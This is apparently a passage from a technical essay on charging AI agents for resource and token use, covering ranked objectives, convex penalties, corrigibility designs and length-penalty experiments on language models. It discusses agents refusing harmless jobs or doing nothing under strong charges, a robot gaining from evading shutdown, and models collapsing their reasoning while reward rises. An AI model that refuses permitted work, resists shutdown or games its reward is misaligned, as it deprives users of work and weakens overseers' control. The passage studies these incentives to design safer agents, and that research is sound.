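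where the positive number $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. The probability of safety stays the same, and the new reward counts only in proportion to it. If the reward is 10 and the rest of the run has a 90% chance of staying safe, the event adds 9. The agent therefore has to keep track of two numbers instead of one.

Ranked rewards have the advantage of keeping the best policies simple. In finite environments, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that one fixed policy, with no randomness, is best from every starting point. Limits on averages do not guarantee this. Suppose an agent may use 10 units on average and can choose between a plan that uses nothing for a value of 0 and one that uses 20 units for a value of 100. Its best policy is to flip a coin between the two plans. The proof assumes that every level of the ranking discounts the future, but the probability of safety in the formula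 above has no discount, so the theorem doesn't directly cover their Safety First agent. An agent with a fixed number of steps can still find its best policy by working backwards from the last step.

A resource budget for a whole run doesn't satisfy the framework's Memorylessness condition as it stands. After using eight of its ten units, an agent should refuse a plan that uses three more, though it could have accepted the same plan at the start. Designers can fix this by counting the amount already used as part of the agent's situation and treating the moment of overrun as a single event.

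The other problem, which is harder to repair, is that this framework treats every future after an unsafe event as equally bad. An agent that accidentally used an eleventh unit would be indifferent between stopping there and taking a million more. The truncated barrier charge had the same flaw. Ranking plans by the amount used avoids this flaw, because the twelfth unit counts against a plan just as much as the second.

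Shakerinava and colleagues also compare priority with the two more familiar methods. If $K$ is the cost of a plan and $Q$ its risk, the three are:

| Method | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Minimises $K$ while keeping $Q$ at or below a limit $\delta$ |
| Penalty | Minimises $K + \lambda Q$, where $\lambda$ is the price of risk |
| Priority | Minimises $Q$, then minimises $K$ among the plans that tie |

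In their example, an agent has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The cost is the length of the path, and the risk is how much of the path lies inside the region. Under priority, the agent walks all the way round the region, as it does under a constraint that allows no risk. Under the penalty, or a constraint that allows some risk, it cuts through part of the region. A heavy enough penalty might also send it all the way round, much as a price above 50 was enough for the first three plans.

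Giving frugality absolute priority differs in practice from imposing a strict constraint when nobody knows what is achievable. If the designers set a budget of half a unit, no plan in the first table qualifies, so the budget can't be used to choose one. A rule that puts frugality first still selects plan A.

### Weights large enough to act like a ranking

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a worked design that tries to get the effect of a ranking from ordinary weights. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five utilities, in order of priority:

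1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions with a large or irreversible impact
5. doing the task

None of these is a resource charge. The fourth comes closest, because it penalises steps that change what the agent could achieve on a range of other goals, and acquiring a large stockpile would often change this.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent actually maximises a single weighted sum, $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$. The ranking comes from "weight gaps", which make the higher weights so large that lower-ranked goals can't outbid them. For example, the gap between impact and the task is

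$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute value of the task reward, so changing one action can gain at most $2B$ on the task. For the guarantee to hold, $c$ must be the smallest penalty for any real impact. If $B$ is 1, $c$ is 0.1 and the task has a weight of 1, then impact needs a weight above 20. If $B$ rises to 100, or $c$ falls to 0.001, the required weight rises to 2,000. If the task reward is unbounded or impacts can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough. A fixed price on plan D has the same two limits.

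Nayebi proves that, with suitable gaps between the weights, the best policy in a one-round game is to wait for human approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid impact and then do the task as well as possible. A second theorem allows for errors in what the agent has learned and how it plans. It bounds the probability of failure by the size of those errors times a constant that depends on how far the weights exceed the required gaps. With $B = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 just satisfy the conditions, and a combined error of 0.01 gives a bound of 11%. Weights of 80, 42, 41, 40 and 1 lower the bound to about 0.6%, provided the heavier weights don't magnify the errors.

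Over many rounds the guarantee is much weaker than it looks. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1 - \gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5),$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. The margin for impact is always less than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, since the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which means $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. Most training uses values close to 1. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps automatically as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but no choice of weights gets round this limit.

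A single reward called "lexicographic" may not even approximate a lexicographic ranking. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on five primary and four secondary items. If an idea passes at least four primary items, the reward counts only primary items; otherwise it counts all nine. A perfect idea therefore scores 5, while an idea that fails two primary items but passes the rest scores 7.

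### Training agents on ranked goals

Designers can also keep the goals separate and build the ranking into the training method. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed two ways to do this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the first, the agent learns to estimate separately how well each action serves each goal. It discards any action that scores more than a small tolerance below the best on the first goal, then uses the second goal to choose among the rest.

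The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates almost never tie exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds the policy a strict ranking would select if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest real difference between any two actions, which designers generally can't know in advance. For the plans above, a tolerance of 0.01 units allows D, and the agent picks it. A tolerance of one unit also allows B, and the agent picks B instead. In a single choice, the tolerance acts like a budget measured from the most frugal plan available. Over a long run, the losses allowed at each step can add up. With a tolerance of 0.01 at each step and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's bound on the total loss is one unit.

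The second method first trains the agent on the top goal, then improves the second goal while trying to keep the first from getting worse by more than a tolerance. It does this by penalizing any shortfall in the first goal and raising the penalty until the shortfall disappears. Applied to resources, this would be a fixed-rate penalty with the rate set during training, so nobody would have to guess whether 50 is enough or 40,000 is needed.

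Skalse and colleagues tested both methods in three small simulated environments, where the first goal was to avoid a safety penalty and the second was to earn reward. In one, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within a safe zone. All the ranked methods learned to behave fairly safely, and the version based on separate estimates earned about as much reward as agents trained with no safety goal.

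In the second test, the agent crossed a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes sometimes moved it off course. The same version was the safest method tested, but it earned no reward. The versions with an adjustable penalty were less safe but earned the most reward.

In the third environment, a busy road junction, agents trained with every method had about as many collisions as a random driver. The ranked agents still learned to earn more reward, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. With a resource charge, this kind of failure would be alarming, because an agent that couldn't learn to be frugal would still pursue the task as if frugality didn't matter, which is roughly the behaviour the charge was meant to prevent. The methods are also designed only to produce a safe policy by the end of training, and don't guarantee safe behaviour while the agent is learning.

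Later work tries to remove the tolerance. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LPPG-RL* that a suitable tolerance depends on the scale of the rewards and takes repeated tuning. Their method starts each training update from the change that would most improve the lowest-ranked goal, then finds the closest change that wouldn't worsen any higher-ranked one. If the goals conflict completely, no such change exists and training stalls, so the algorithm sometimes trains on only the top few goals. It beat earlier ranked methods in a two-dimensional navigation task, a much simpler setting than that of an agent with a cloud account. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A model learns from several specialist models, and the method modifies a specialist's corrections when they conflict with those of a higher-priority specialist.

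### Does safety require an infinite weight?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that no finite weight is enough for some safety goals. Utilities are Archimedean if enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one goal to outweigh any number of gains on another, as a strict ranking of goals does.

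One example is a robot that should shut down when told to and gets a bonus for obeying. If evading shutdown would let it gain up to 10 units of utility on one task, a bonus of 11 is enough to make it obey. If evading shutdown once lets it complete three such tasks, the bonus has to exceed 30, and if the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the robot couldn't rank two obedient options that were both worth infinity. A ranked pair of utilities solves both problems, because the robot compares options by obedience first and uses task utility only to choose between equally obedient ones.

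The same argument applies to a one-off acquisition with lasting benefits. If a generator uses one unit and adds 50 to the reward from each of 1,000 later jobs, a fixed charge has to exceed 50,000 to deter the agent from acquiring it. But "requires" in the paper's title is too strong. A finite weight is enough if the total task reward has a known limit, as it did for the streetlamp controller with its five-year term. The case for a true ranking holds only if there is no such limit or nobody knows what it is.

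Benavoli and colleagues accept that absolute priority suits some instructions better than others. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider shutdown easier because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. Frugality seems closer to the driving case, because nearly every action uses some resources and the agent can rarely be certain how much.

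The broader reply is that few real goals rule out every trade-off. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals that do may be uncommon in practice. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson discusses the example of people who say they would never risk death for a trivial gain but still cross the road to pick up a £5 note. He agrees that such behaviour doesn't prove that absolute priority is irrational. He argues instead that absolute priority fits badly with caring about a quantity that varies smoothly.

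Suppose a designer would accept a small chance that a job uses three units instead of two, in return for a better result. A slightly smaller chance of four units should then be just as acceptable, as should an even smaller chance of five, and so on. Each step is hard to refuse, but together they lead the designer to accept a tiny chance of using a million units for the same modest improvement. To keep an absolute priority, the designer has to stop at some number and hold that using one more unit is so much worse that no reduction in its probability could make up for it.

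Stefánsson shows that stopping acquisition is consistent if there is a threshold beyond which outcomes count as catastrophic. Avoiding catastrophic outcomes then takes absolute priority, while ordinary trade-offs can apply among the acceptable ones. For batteries or electricity, it is hard to see why the threshold should fall at one unit and not the next. The threshold is easier to place for shares in a company, because owning more than 50% usually brings control.

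## Why do strong charges make agents idle, and can their strength be tuned?

Ranking frugality first led the agent to pick a plan that achieved nothing. A strong enough convex charge can also make an agent idle, meaning that its best policy under the charge is to do nothing or almost nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated tests of safe behaviour, notes that penalties for affecting the world may lead an agent to avoid pursuing its objective. Similarly, a language model's answers can shrink almost to nothing when training heavily penalizes length.

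Designers therefore want a charge strong enough to deter stockpiling but weak enough to let the agent finish its job. Such a charge doesn't always exist, and when it does, designers have to find it without first setting the charge too low.

### Why the task stops counting

If an agent minimizes resource use before considering task reward, the reward matters only when plans tie on resource use, and exact ties are rare. A more precise meter makes ties rarer and the agent more idle. Suppose an agent can do nothing or choose among a hundred plans, whose resource use is spread uniformly at random between 0 and 10 units. If the meter rounds down to whole units, about ten plans measure as zero and tie with doing nothing, so the agent picks the most valuable of them. If the meter rounds down to thousandths of a unit, there is only about a 1% chance that any plan measures as zero. If none does, the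 agent does nothing, however good the plans are.

A convex charge never makes the agent ignore the task in this way. The charge on the first units is small, so small jobs usually go ahead, but the agent may refuse jobs that need many units at once. Under a charge of $x^2$, a job that uses two units and is worth 10 incurs a charge of 4, and the agent does it. A repair that uses 20 units and is worth 300 incurs a charge of 400, and the agent refuses it, even though the repair gives three times as much value per unit. Halving the charge would let the repair go ahead, but it would also double the amount the agent takes of anything it can acquire one unit at a time.

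Uncertainty about use makes this worse. Consider a job that always uses 10 units and another that uses either 0 or 20, with equal probability. Both use 10 on average, but their average charges differ:

| Charge | Always 10 units | 0 or 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 10 |
| $x^2$ | 100 | 200 |
| $x^4$ | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| $e^x - 1$ | about 22,000 | about 243 million |

When the charge is the square of use, the average charge equals the square of the average use plus the variance. That is $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$ for the uncertain job and $10^2 = 100$ for the steady one, so if each job is worth 150, the agent does the steady one and refuses the uncertain one. Agents tend to know least about what unfamiliar jobs will require, so a convex charge makes them most reluctant to take those jobs. Some designers would welcome that caution, but the agent may also refuse a harmless job because it can't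 predict how much electricity the job will use.

Metering more resources can also make an agent idle. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) describes "decision paralysis" in agents that judge each action by its worst score on any objective. With enough objectives, every action scores badly on something, so doing nothing scores best. For example, if an action has an independent 95% chance of leaving each of 50 resources untouched, it has only about an 8% chance of leaving them all untouched.

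### From idle to reckless

The strength of a charge is the coefficient $k$ in

$$v - kc,$$

where $v$ is a plan's task reward and $c$ is its charge before the designers scale it. When $k$ is large enough, the plan with the smallest charge wins. When $k$ is small enough, the agent goes back to being an ordinary maximiser and picks the plan with the highest task reward, whatever it uses.

As designers lower $k$, the agent moves to plans with higher rewards and higher charges and never moves back, because lowering $k$ always helps the plan with the larger charge more. The agent switches to such a plan when $k$ falls below the extra reward divided by the extra charge. The same ratio determined the choice between plans A, B and C under a fixed price.

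Some useful plans never get their turn. Here is an agent with a choice of doing nothing, doing a useful job or carrying out a disastrous plan that would score even better on the task:

| Plan | Units used | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Useful job | 5 | 0.4 |
| Disastrous plan | 10 | 1 |

This agent does nothing at any fixed price above 0.1 per unit and carries out the disastrous plan at any price below that. It never does the useful job, because the disastrous plan gives more reward per unit. Under a squared charge, which is convex, the useful job's charge is 25 and the disastrous plan's is 100 before scaling by $k$, and the useful job is the best option for any $k$ between 0.008 and 0.016.

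Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) warned about this kind of jump in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They were designing agents that are penalized for changing the world. The agent's objective has the same form as one with a resource charge, a task reward with an upper limit minus a scaled penalty. The obvious procedure is to start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weaken it until the AI does something useful. They point out that the AI might stay idle through a million small steps, and the next step might then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

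They also doubt that a safe range always exists. If people can tell that the AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, and the news might affect economic policy or future AI research. An AI that could foresee these effects would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. A resource charge is less exposed to this problem because news about an agent doesn't change, for example, the number of batteries it has. The problem returns if designers also count everything that other people use as a result of the agent's actions.

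### How much room is there?

Designers who know a few facts about the available plans can prove that a safe range of charge strengths exists and calculate its width. Suppose task rewards run from 0 to 1 and doing nothing uses no resources. The best useful plan uses at most one unit, and its reward is at least 0.3 higher than that of any plan too poor to count as useful. Every catastrophic plan uses at least 10 units.

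Start with a fixed price of $k$ per unit. The best useful plan pays a charge of at most $k$, so when $k$ is 0.3 or less, it does at least as well as any of the poor plans. A catastrophic plan is worth at most 1 and pays at least $10k$, so it is worse than doing nothing when $k$ is above 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3, then, the agent does something useful and avoids catastrophe. In general, the top of the safe range is at least

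$$\frac{\text{smallest catastrophic charge}}{\text{largest useful charge}} \times \text{gap in reward}$$

times the bottom, which here is $10 \times 0.3 = 3$. If this factor is $1 + \alpha$, the range has a buffer of $\alpha$, so the buffer here is 2.

Designers who start with a high $k$ and halve it each time are certain to land in this range, because it spans more than a factor of two. They do have to start high, though, and a coefficient of 1 may be very strict or very lax, depending on the units. A sensible starting point is a $k$ at which the agent wouldn't find even a single screw worth buying.

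The estimate is also conservative. If the designers know that the best useful plan is worth 0.7, a catastrophe can add at most 0.3 to the reward while using at least nine more units. The bottom of the range then falls to about 0.033, and the factor rises from three to nine.

If the charge rises with the square of use, a tenfold gap in use becomes a hundredfold gap in charge. The factor then rises to $100 \times 0.3 = 30$, and the buffer rises from 2 to 29. The safe coefficients run from 0.01 to 0.3. With the fourth power, they run from 0.0001 to 0.3.

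These wider ranges overstate the benefit, though, because a coefficient that is ten times too low has less effect under a steeper charge. Another way to compare the charges is to set each one just strong enough to rule out every catastrophe of 10 units or more, and ask how large a useful job can still go ahead:

| Rule | Safe range of $k$ when the useful job uses one unit | Largest useful job guaranteed to go ahead |
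|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Threefold | 3 units |
| Charge of $kx^2$ | 30-fold | 5.5 units |
| Charge of $kx^4$ | 3,000-fold | 7.4 units |
| Budget | No coefficient to set | Just under 10 units |

By this measure, the squared charge allows a job nearly twice as large as the fixed price does, and a budget does best. If designers know the level of resource use at which catastrophes begin and can enforce a limit there, a convex charge adds little except an incentive to use less below the limit. Convex charges are more useful when nobody knows where to set the limit.

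One assumption behind this calculation is that each plan's resource use is certain. If the useful plan normally uses one unit but has a 1% chance of using five, its average charge under the square rises from 1 to 1.24, and the 30-fold range narrows to 24-fold. Under the fourth power, the average charge rises to 7.24, and the 3,000-fold range narrows to about 414-fold. Uncertainty about the catastrophic plans does not narrow the range, because their average square is at least 100 as long as they use at least 10 units on average.

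The limit on the task reward matters more. The guaranteed range would vanish under the fixed price if some catastrophic plan were worth 3 to the agent instead of 1, and under the squared charge if the plan were worth 30. If the task reward is unlimited, there is no guarantee, because however large the charge, some plan might have a reward that exceeds it.

These charges also deter catastrophes only if catastrophes use more of the metered resource than useful work does. Deleting a hospital's records takes very little electricity. If a catastrophe uses half as much as the useful job, its charge is half the job's under a fixed price per unit and a quarter under a squared charge. A steeper charge magnifies relative differences in use, even when the catastrophe uses less.

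### What agents did in small simulated tests

The experiments on this subject mostly use grids of a few squares, and they penalize side effects instead of resource use. But they show what happens when an agent has to learn under a penalty, which the calculations above leave out.

Smith and colleagues used four tasks that Peter Vamplew and others had designed for low-impact agents. In two, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it is carrying two. In one version a dropped bottle breaks, and in the other the agent can pick it up again. In the third, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest push traps the box in a corner permanently. In the fourth, the agent can walk around a corridor in ten moves, go through some doors in six and leave them open, or go through in eight and close them behind it. Each agent receives one reward for performance and another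 for avoiding side effects.

Vamplew's method was a thresholded ranking, in which the agent first tries to keep side effects within a set level and only then maximises performance. In the version with breakable bottles, these agents sometimes froze during training. An exploratory move could leave the agent where every way of finishing the job carried an unacceptable risk of breaking a bottle, so it stopped trying. In some runs, performance levelled off around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around episode 4,000.

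Smith and colleagues tried smooth formulas instead. The one they favoured, split-function exp-log loss aversion or SFELLA, converts each reward $x$ into

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and adds up the results. Gains count for less and less, while losses count for exponentially more. A performance gain of 100 adds about 4.6, which is enough to outweigh a loss of 1 on side effects but not a loss of 2. To outweigh a loss of 3, the gain would have to be nearly 200 million. Safety comes close to having absolute priority here, but performance always keeps some influence, so the agent has a reason to go on learning the task.

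They also tested a plain squared penalty on side effects with an unmodified performance reward, which is the convex charge in another setting. The table gives average scores over 5,000 training episodes. Scores combine performance and side effects, and higher is better.

| Task | Squared penalty | SFELLA | Thresholded ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 0.94 | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.94 | 27.44 | 26.40 |
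| Doors | −0.56 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Box | −15.35 | 11.06 | 10.91 |

After training, the best of the new formulas and the thresholded ranking scored almost the same, so SFELLA's advantage with the breakable bottles came from making fewer mistakes during training. Its good result with the box did not hold up in later runs, where it averaged −10.29 and the thresholded agent averaged 10.76.

The squared penalty scored poorly in the table mainly because it was too weak. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect reward by 10, which makes its square 100 times larger, the score in the box task rose from −15.35 to 10.75. With breakable bottles it rose from 0.94 to 6.45. Multiplying by 100 instead of 10 made little difference to the box task but lowered the bottle score to 2.03. These results fit the idea that the penalty works well within a range of strengths and worse on either side of it,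 although the width of that range clearly varied between tasks.

This was also a somewhat unfair test of the squared penalty. The tasks measured changes in side effects, with a positive number for cleaning up a mess. Squaring removes the sign, so the agent was penalized for cleaning up as well as for making a mess. A resource charge would have the same flaw if designers squared each change in an agent's holdings, because it would penalize returning batteries as well as buying them.

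SFELLA has an interesting property as a resource charge. If each unit is worth $b$, the agent maximises

$$\ln(1 + bx) - (e^x - 1).$$

The agent stops at about 0.54 units when $b$ is 20 and at about 0.57 when $b$ is 2,000, and it never reaches 0.568 however large $b$ gets. Its cap is therefore almost as steady as a budget, but the agent isn't idle as long as each unit is worth more than 1. The designers still have to decide how many batteries make up a unit, and the agent would barely respond in a real emergency.

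### When the learning method causes the failure

An agent can fail at its job even when its designers have ranked the job first. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, studied a maze where an agent's first priority was to reach a goal and its second was to avoid bad squares. They used a thresholded version of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent earned reward for the first priority only at the goal. If the agent discounts future rewards, every action before the last one falls short of the threshold, so it pursues only the goal and ignores the bad squares. If it doesn't discount them, every action that leaves the goal within reach meets the threshold, so the agent need never reach it.

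Unlike an idle agent, this wandering agent isn't useless because of the charge, so lowering the charge wouldn't help. Tercan and Prabhu also describe an earlier finding, more relevant to resources, that the method fails when the top-ranked reward arrives during a run, as a resource charge normally does, because the agent ignores what it has already received. The remedy is to track past use, as with a budget for the whole run.

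Their own method protects the higher-ranked goals at each training update, much as LPPG-RL does. Seven of ten training runs produced an agent that succeeded at least 90% of the time when avoiding bad squares came first, which is the closer parallel to putting frugality first, and four of ten did when reaching the goal came first. These results are better than the older method's, but a designer would still have to check each trained agent before trusting it.

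Small errors in an agent's estimates can also make a threshold unreliable. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a submarine choosing between ten options that traded treasure against time. They made all the estimates too optimistic by the same amount and counted the wrong choices. An agent that used fixed weights made none, because the error raised every option's score equally. An agent with a time limit made many wrong choices even when the error was tiny, and almost always chose wrongly when the error was large. In one case, the limit was 13 steps, and an option with 18.5 units of treasure ranked eighth because it took 14. An error of 2.5 made it appear to take only 11.5 steps, so the agent ranked it first.

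A resource agent with the same optimism would exceed its budget. A slightly too pessimistic one would turn down work that fit within its budget, and its designers might conclude that the budget was too small.

Vamplew and colleagues found another problem that affects convex charges. Many learning agents store the average result of each action and apply the charge formula to that average. Such an agent would calculate a charge of $10^2 = 100$ for the job that uses either 0 or 20 units, when the true average charge is 200. It would then prefer that job to one that always uses 11 units and is charged 121. The researchers demonstrated the effect with a different curved formula and two actions. The correct action was worth 9 whichever way it turned out, but an agent that averaged the outcomes first valued it at only 5, below the other action's 7. When the learning rate (how far each new result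 shifts the estimate) was 0.7 or lower, all but one trial ended with the wrong choice. An agent trained this way may lack the caution that a convex charge is supposed to provide, even though the charge is correct.

### Letting the useful work through

Designers can allow the particular work they want without weakening the charge on everything. Armstrong and Levinstein offer several ways of doing this for low-impact agents. In one, two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, with one calculating the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact, and each AI gives it. Together they hit the asteroid. This method fails if the AIs can move around and discover that both are switched on. It also wouldn't get around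 a resource charge, since each AI would still be charged for the electricity it used.

In another proposal, an AI picks one stock out of a thousand. If the AI is off, a random process picks instead. People later announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others, which would happen by luck one time in a thousand. The AI's penalty compares the world where it picked the winner with the world where the random process did. The AI can therefore make success much more likely without penalty, as long as the world looks much as it would have after a lucky guess. A version for resources would charge a repair agent only for what it used beyond an ordinary successful repair. This requires a record of ordinary repairs, and the agent would have no reason to use less than the people who did them.

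Their simplest proposal is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty, so that it can send a message without being penalized for the message's effects. They warn that the message itself may still be dangerous. The equivalent for resources is a free allowance. If the first 20 units are free and the charge on the rest is $(x - 20)^2$, the repair worth 300 goes ahead without any charge. However, the allowance also lets the agent acquire more in other cases. An agent that can acquire units one at a time, each worth 15 to it, stops at 7.5 units under the plain squared charge and at 27.5 with the allowance. It will also take all 20 free units for a job that needs only two, if the extra units are of any use to it.

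Granting an allowance for one job at a time would avoid most of that waste, but somebody has to notice when a job needs one. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent compare the action it would choose by simply adding its objectives with the one it chooses under the curved formula. If the formula rules out an action that simple addition would have selected, and no other usable plan remains, the agent asks a human for help. If both methods lead to doing nothing, it doesn't ask. A fixed charge of 1 per unit would have allowed the 20-unit repair, but the squared charge rules it out, so the agent would ask. Its owner could then allow the 20 units for that repair and leave the charge as it was for everything else.

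## What happens when language models are trained under strong token charges?

Many developers already charge language models for the text they produce. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. Models often produce long, repetitive reasoning even for trivial questions, and *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys dozens of methods for shortening it. Experiments with these methods show how strong charges affect agents far more capable than those in gridworlds.

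Tokens are an unusual resource, though, because a model uses them but can't accumulate them. Token charges can therefore show whether a charge makes an agent timid or leads it to cut corners on things the charge doesn't cover. They are weak evidence on whether a charge would stop an agent from accumulating money or hardware.

### How training charges for tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well. Most of these experiments use a method called GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, often eight or sixteen, and a program scores each answer. Training then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

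$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

This number is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers like it more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without a charge, a correct answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With a charge of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8 and one of 5,000 tokens scores 0.5, so the model learns to write more like the shorter one.

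### Four shapes of charge

Write $L$ for the number of tokens in an answer, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests a plain fixed price:

$$c - 0.005L.$$

A training method called DAPO uses a steep penalty near a limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes its charge, which is zero until an answer comes within $W$ tokens of the maximum length $M$ and then climbs to 1:

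$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le M - W \\ \dfrac{L - (M - W)}{W} & \text{if } M - W < L \le M \\ 1 & \text{if } L > M. \end{cases}$$

A hard cut-off gives no reward at all beyond a limit. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an agent pays for each tool it uses, and $J$ is the quality of its answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Its reward is

$$\begin{cases} J & \text{if total cost} \le B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

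The "powered" penalty of Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, has a marginal charge that falls with length:

$$c\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a correct answer scores 1.4 at 100 tokens and 1.04 at 10,000. The marginal charge falls from 0.002 per token at 100 tokens to a thousandth of that at 10,000, whereas under a convex charge it would rise with token use.

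None of these rewards includes a charge that rises smoothly and without end, as the square of use does. DAPO's comes closest, but it flattens at the length limit. The experiments are therefore better tests of strong charges than of steeply rising ones.

### When the model stops reasoning

*Selective Latent Thinking* applied its fixed charge to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After 50 training steps, the average answer shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

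The shorter answers scored better under the reward. They reduced charges by about 0.25 per question and accuracy by only 0.18, so the average score on these problems rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. The token charge was too high for the extra reasoning to be worthwhile. On a harder version of the test, the original model got 15.3% right with an average charge of 0.49, so it scored lower than a model that wrote nothing would have.

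Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, describe two ways in which training can fail. In "length collapse", answers shrink drastically while the reward keeps rising. In "training collapse", the reward falls along with the length. They compared several rewards on two open models, averaging over five tests of mathematics and science:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Tokens | Llama3.1-8B: accuracy | Tokens |
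|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3% | 745 | 15.9% | 697 |
| With a cosine length charge | 33.7% | 463 | 9.5% | 9 |
| With the Kimi 1.5 length charge | 35.9% | 424 | 13.3% | 98 |
| With a conciseness bonus for correct answers | 42.5% | 597 | 16.4% | 425 |

Nine tokens is enough for a final answer and little else. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the Llama model under the cosine charge scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. On a competition mathematics test, its accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0%.

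The Kimi charge, which the developers of the Kimi 1.5 model designed, has a feature that may encourage this. It depends on where an answer's length falls between the shortest and longest in its group:

$$0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}.$$

A correct answer gains 0.5 if it is the shortest in its group and loses 0.5 if it is the longest. The pressure to be short is therefore the same for a group of answers between 50 and 100 tokens as for a group between 5,000 and 10,000, whereas a fixed charge per token matters less as answers shrink.

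The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping model that almost stopped reasoning explicitly when trained under a length charge. The model predicts a customer's next search from recent clicks and purchases. With no charge, reinforcement learning produced a model with a quality score of 73.2% and a median of 62 reasoning tokens. The team then subtracted a length charge from every answer's score, good or bad. At first, quality was 72.8% with a median of only six tokens. As training continued, however, the share of answers with any explicit reasoning fell from 72% to 0.2%. Quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below its level before reinforcement learning, and 10.5% of the outputs were unusable.

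The searches still read well, scoring 0.806 for expression compared with 0.764 for the model trained without a charge. But their score for fitting the customer's behaviour had roughly halved, from 0.762 to 0.388. Developers who stopped early, or who checked only whether the searches sounded natural, would have missed the failure.

A model can be charged for every answer without collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. They rewarded it for meeting detailed criteria, which favours longer reasoning, and added a linear length charge to counter this. Reasoning length settled at a stable level. As with the streetlamp controller's batteries, a constant charge per unit can work when each additional unit is worth less than the last.

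### How the scoring adds to the damage

A small charge per token can add up to more than the reward for a correct answer on hard questions. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied a reward of $1 - \gamma L$ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens. If $\gamma$ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, so training would favor a wrong answer. One of their models used about that many tokens, on average, for questions from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Peng and colleagues call this a mismatch between penalty and difficulty, because the same charge suppresses reasoning that hard questions need and leaves unnecessary tokens in answers to easy ones.

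Their other diagnosis concerns the comparison within the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with lengths of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their average length is 5,000, but the six wrong answers count as zero, so the formula in effect compares each correct answer with a length of 1,250. At a price of 0.0001, the longer correct answer has an advantage of only 0.28, where it would have had 1.73 without the charge. The model has found a correct solution to a hard question, and training barely reinforces it. (If both correct answers had the same length, dividing by the spread of scores would cancel the effect, so the damage depends on how much lengths vary.)

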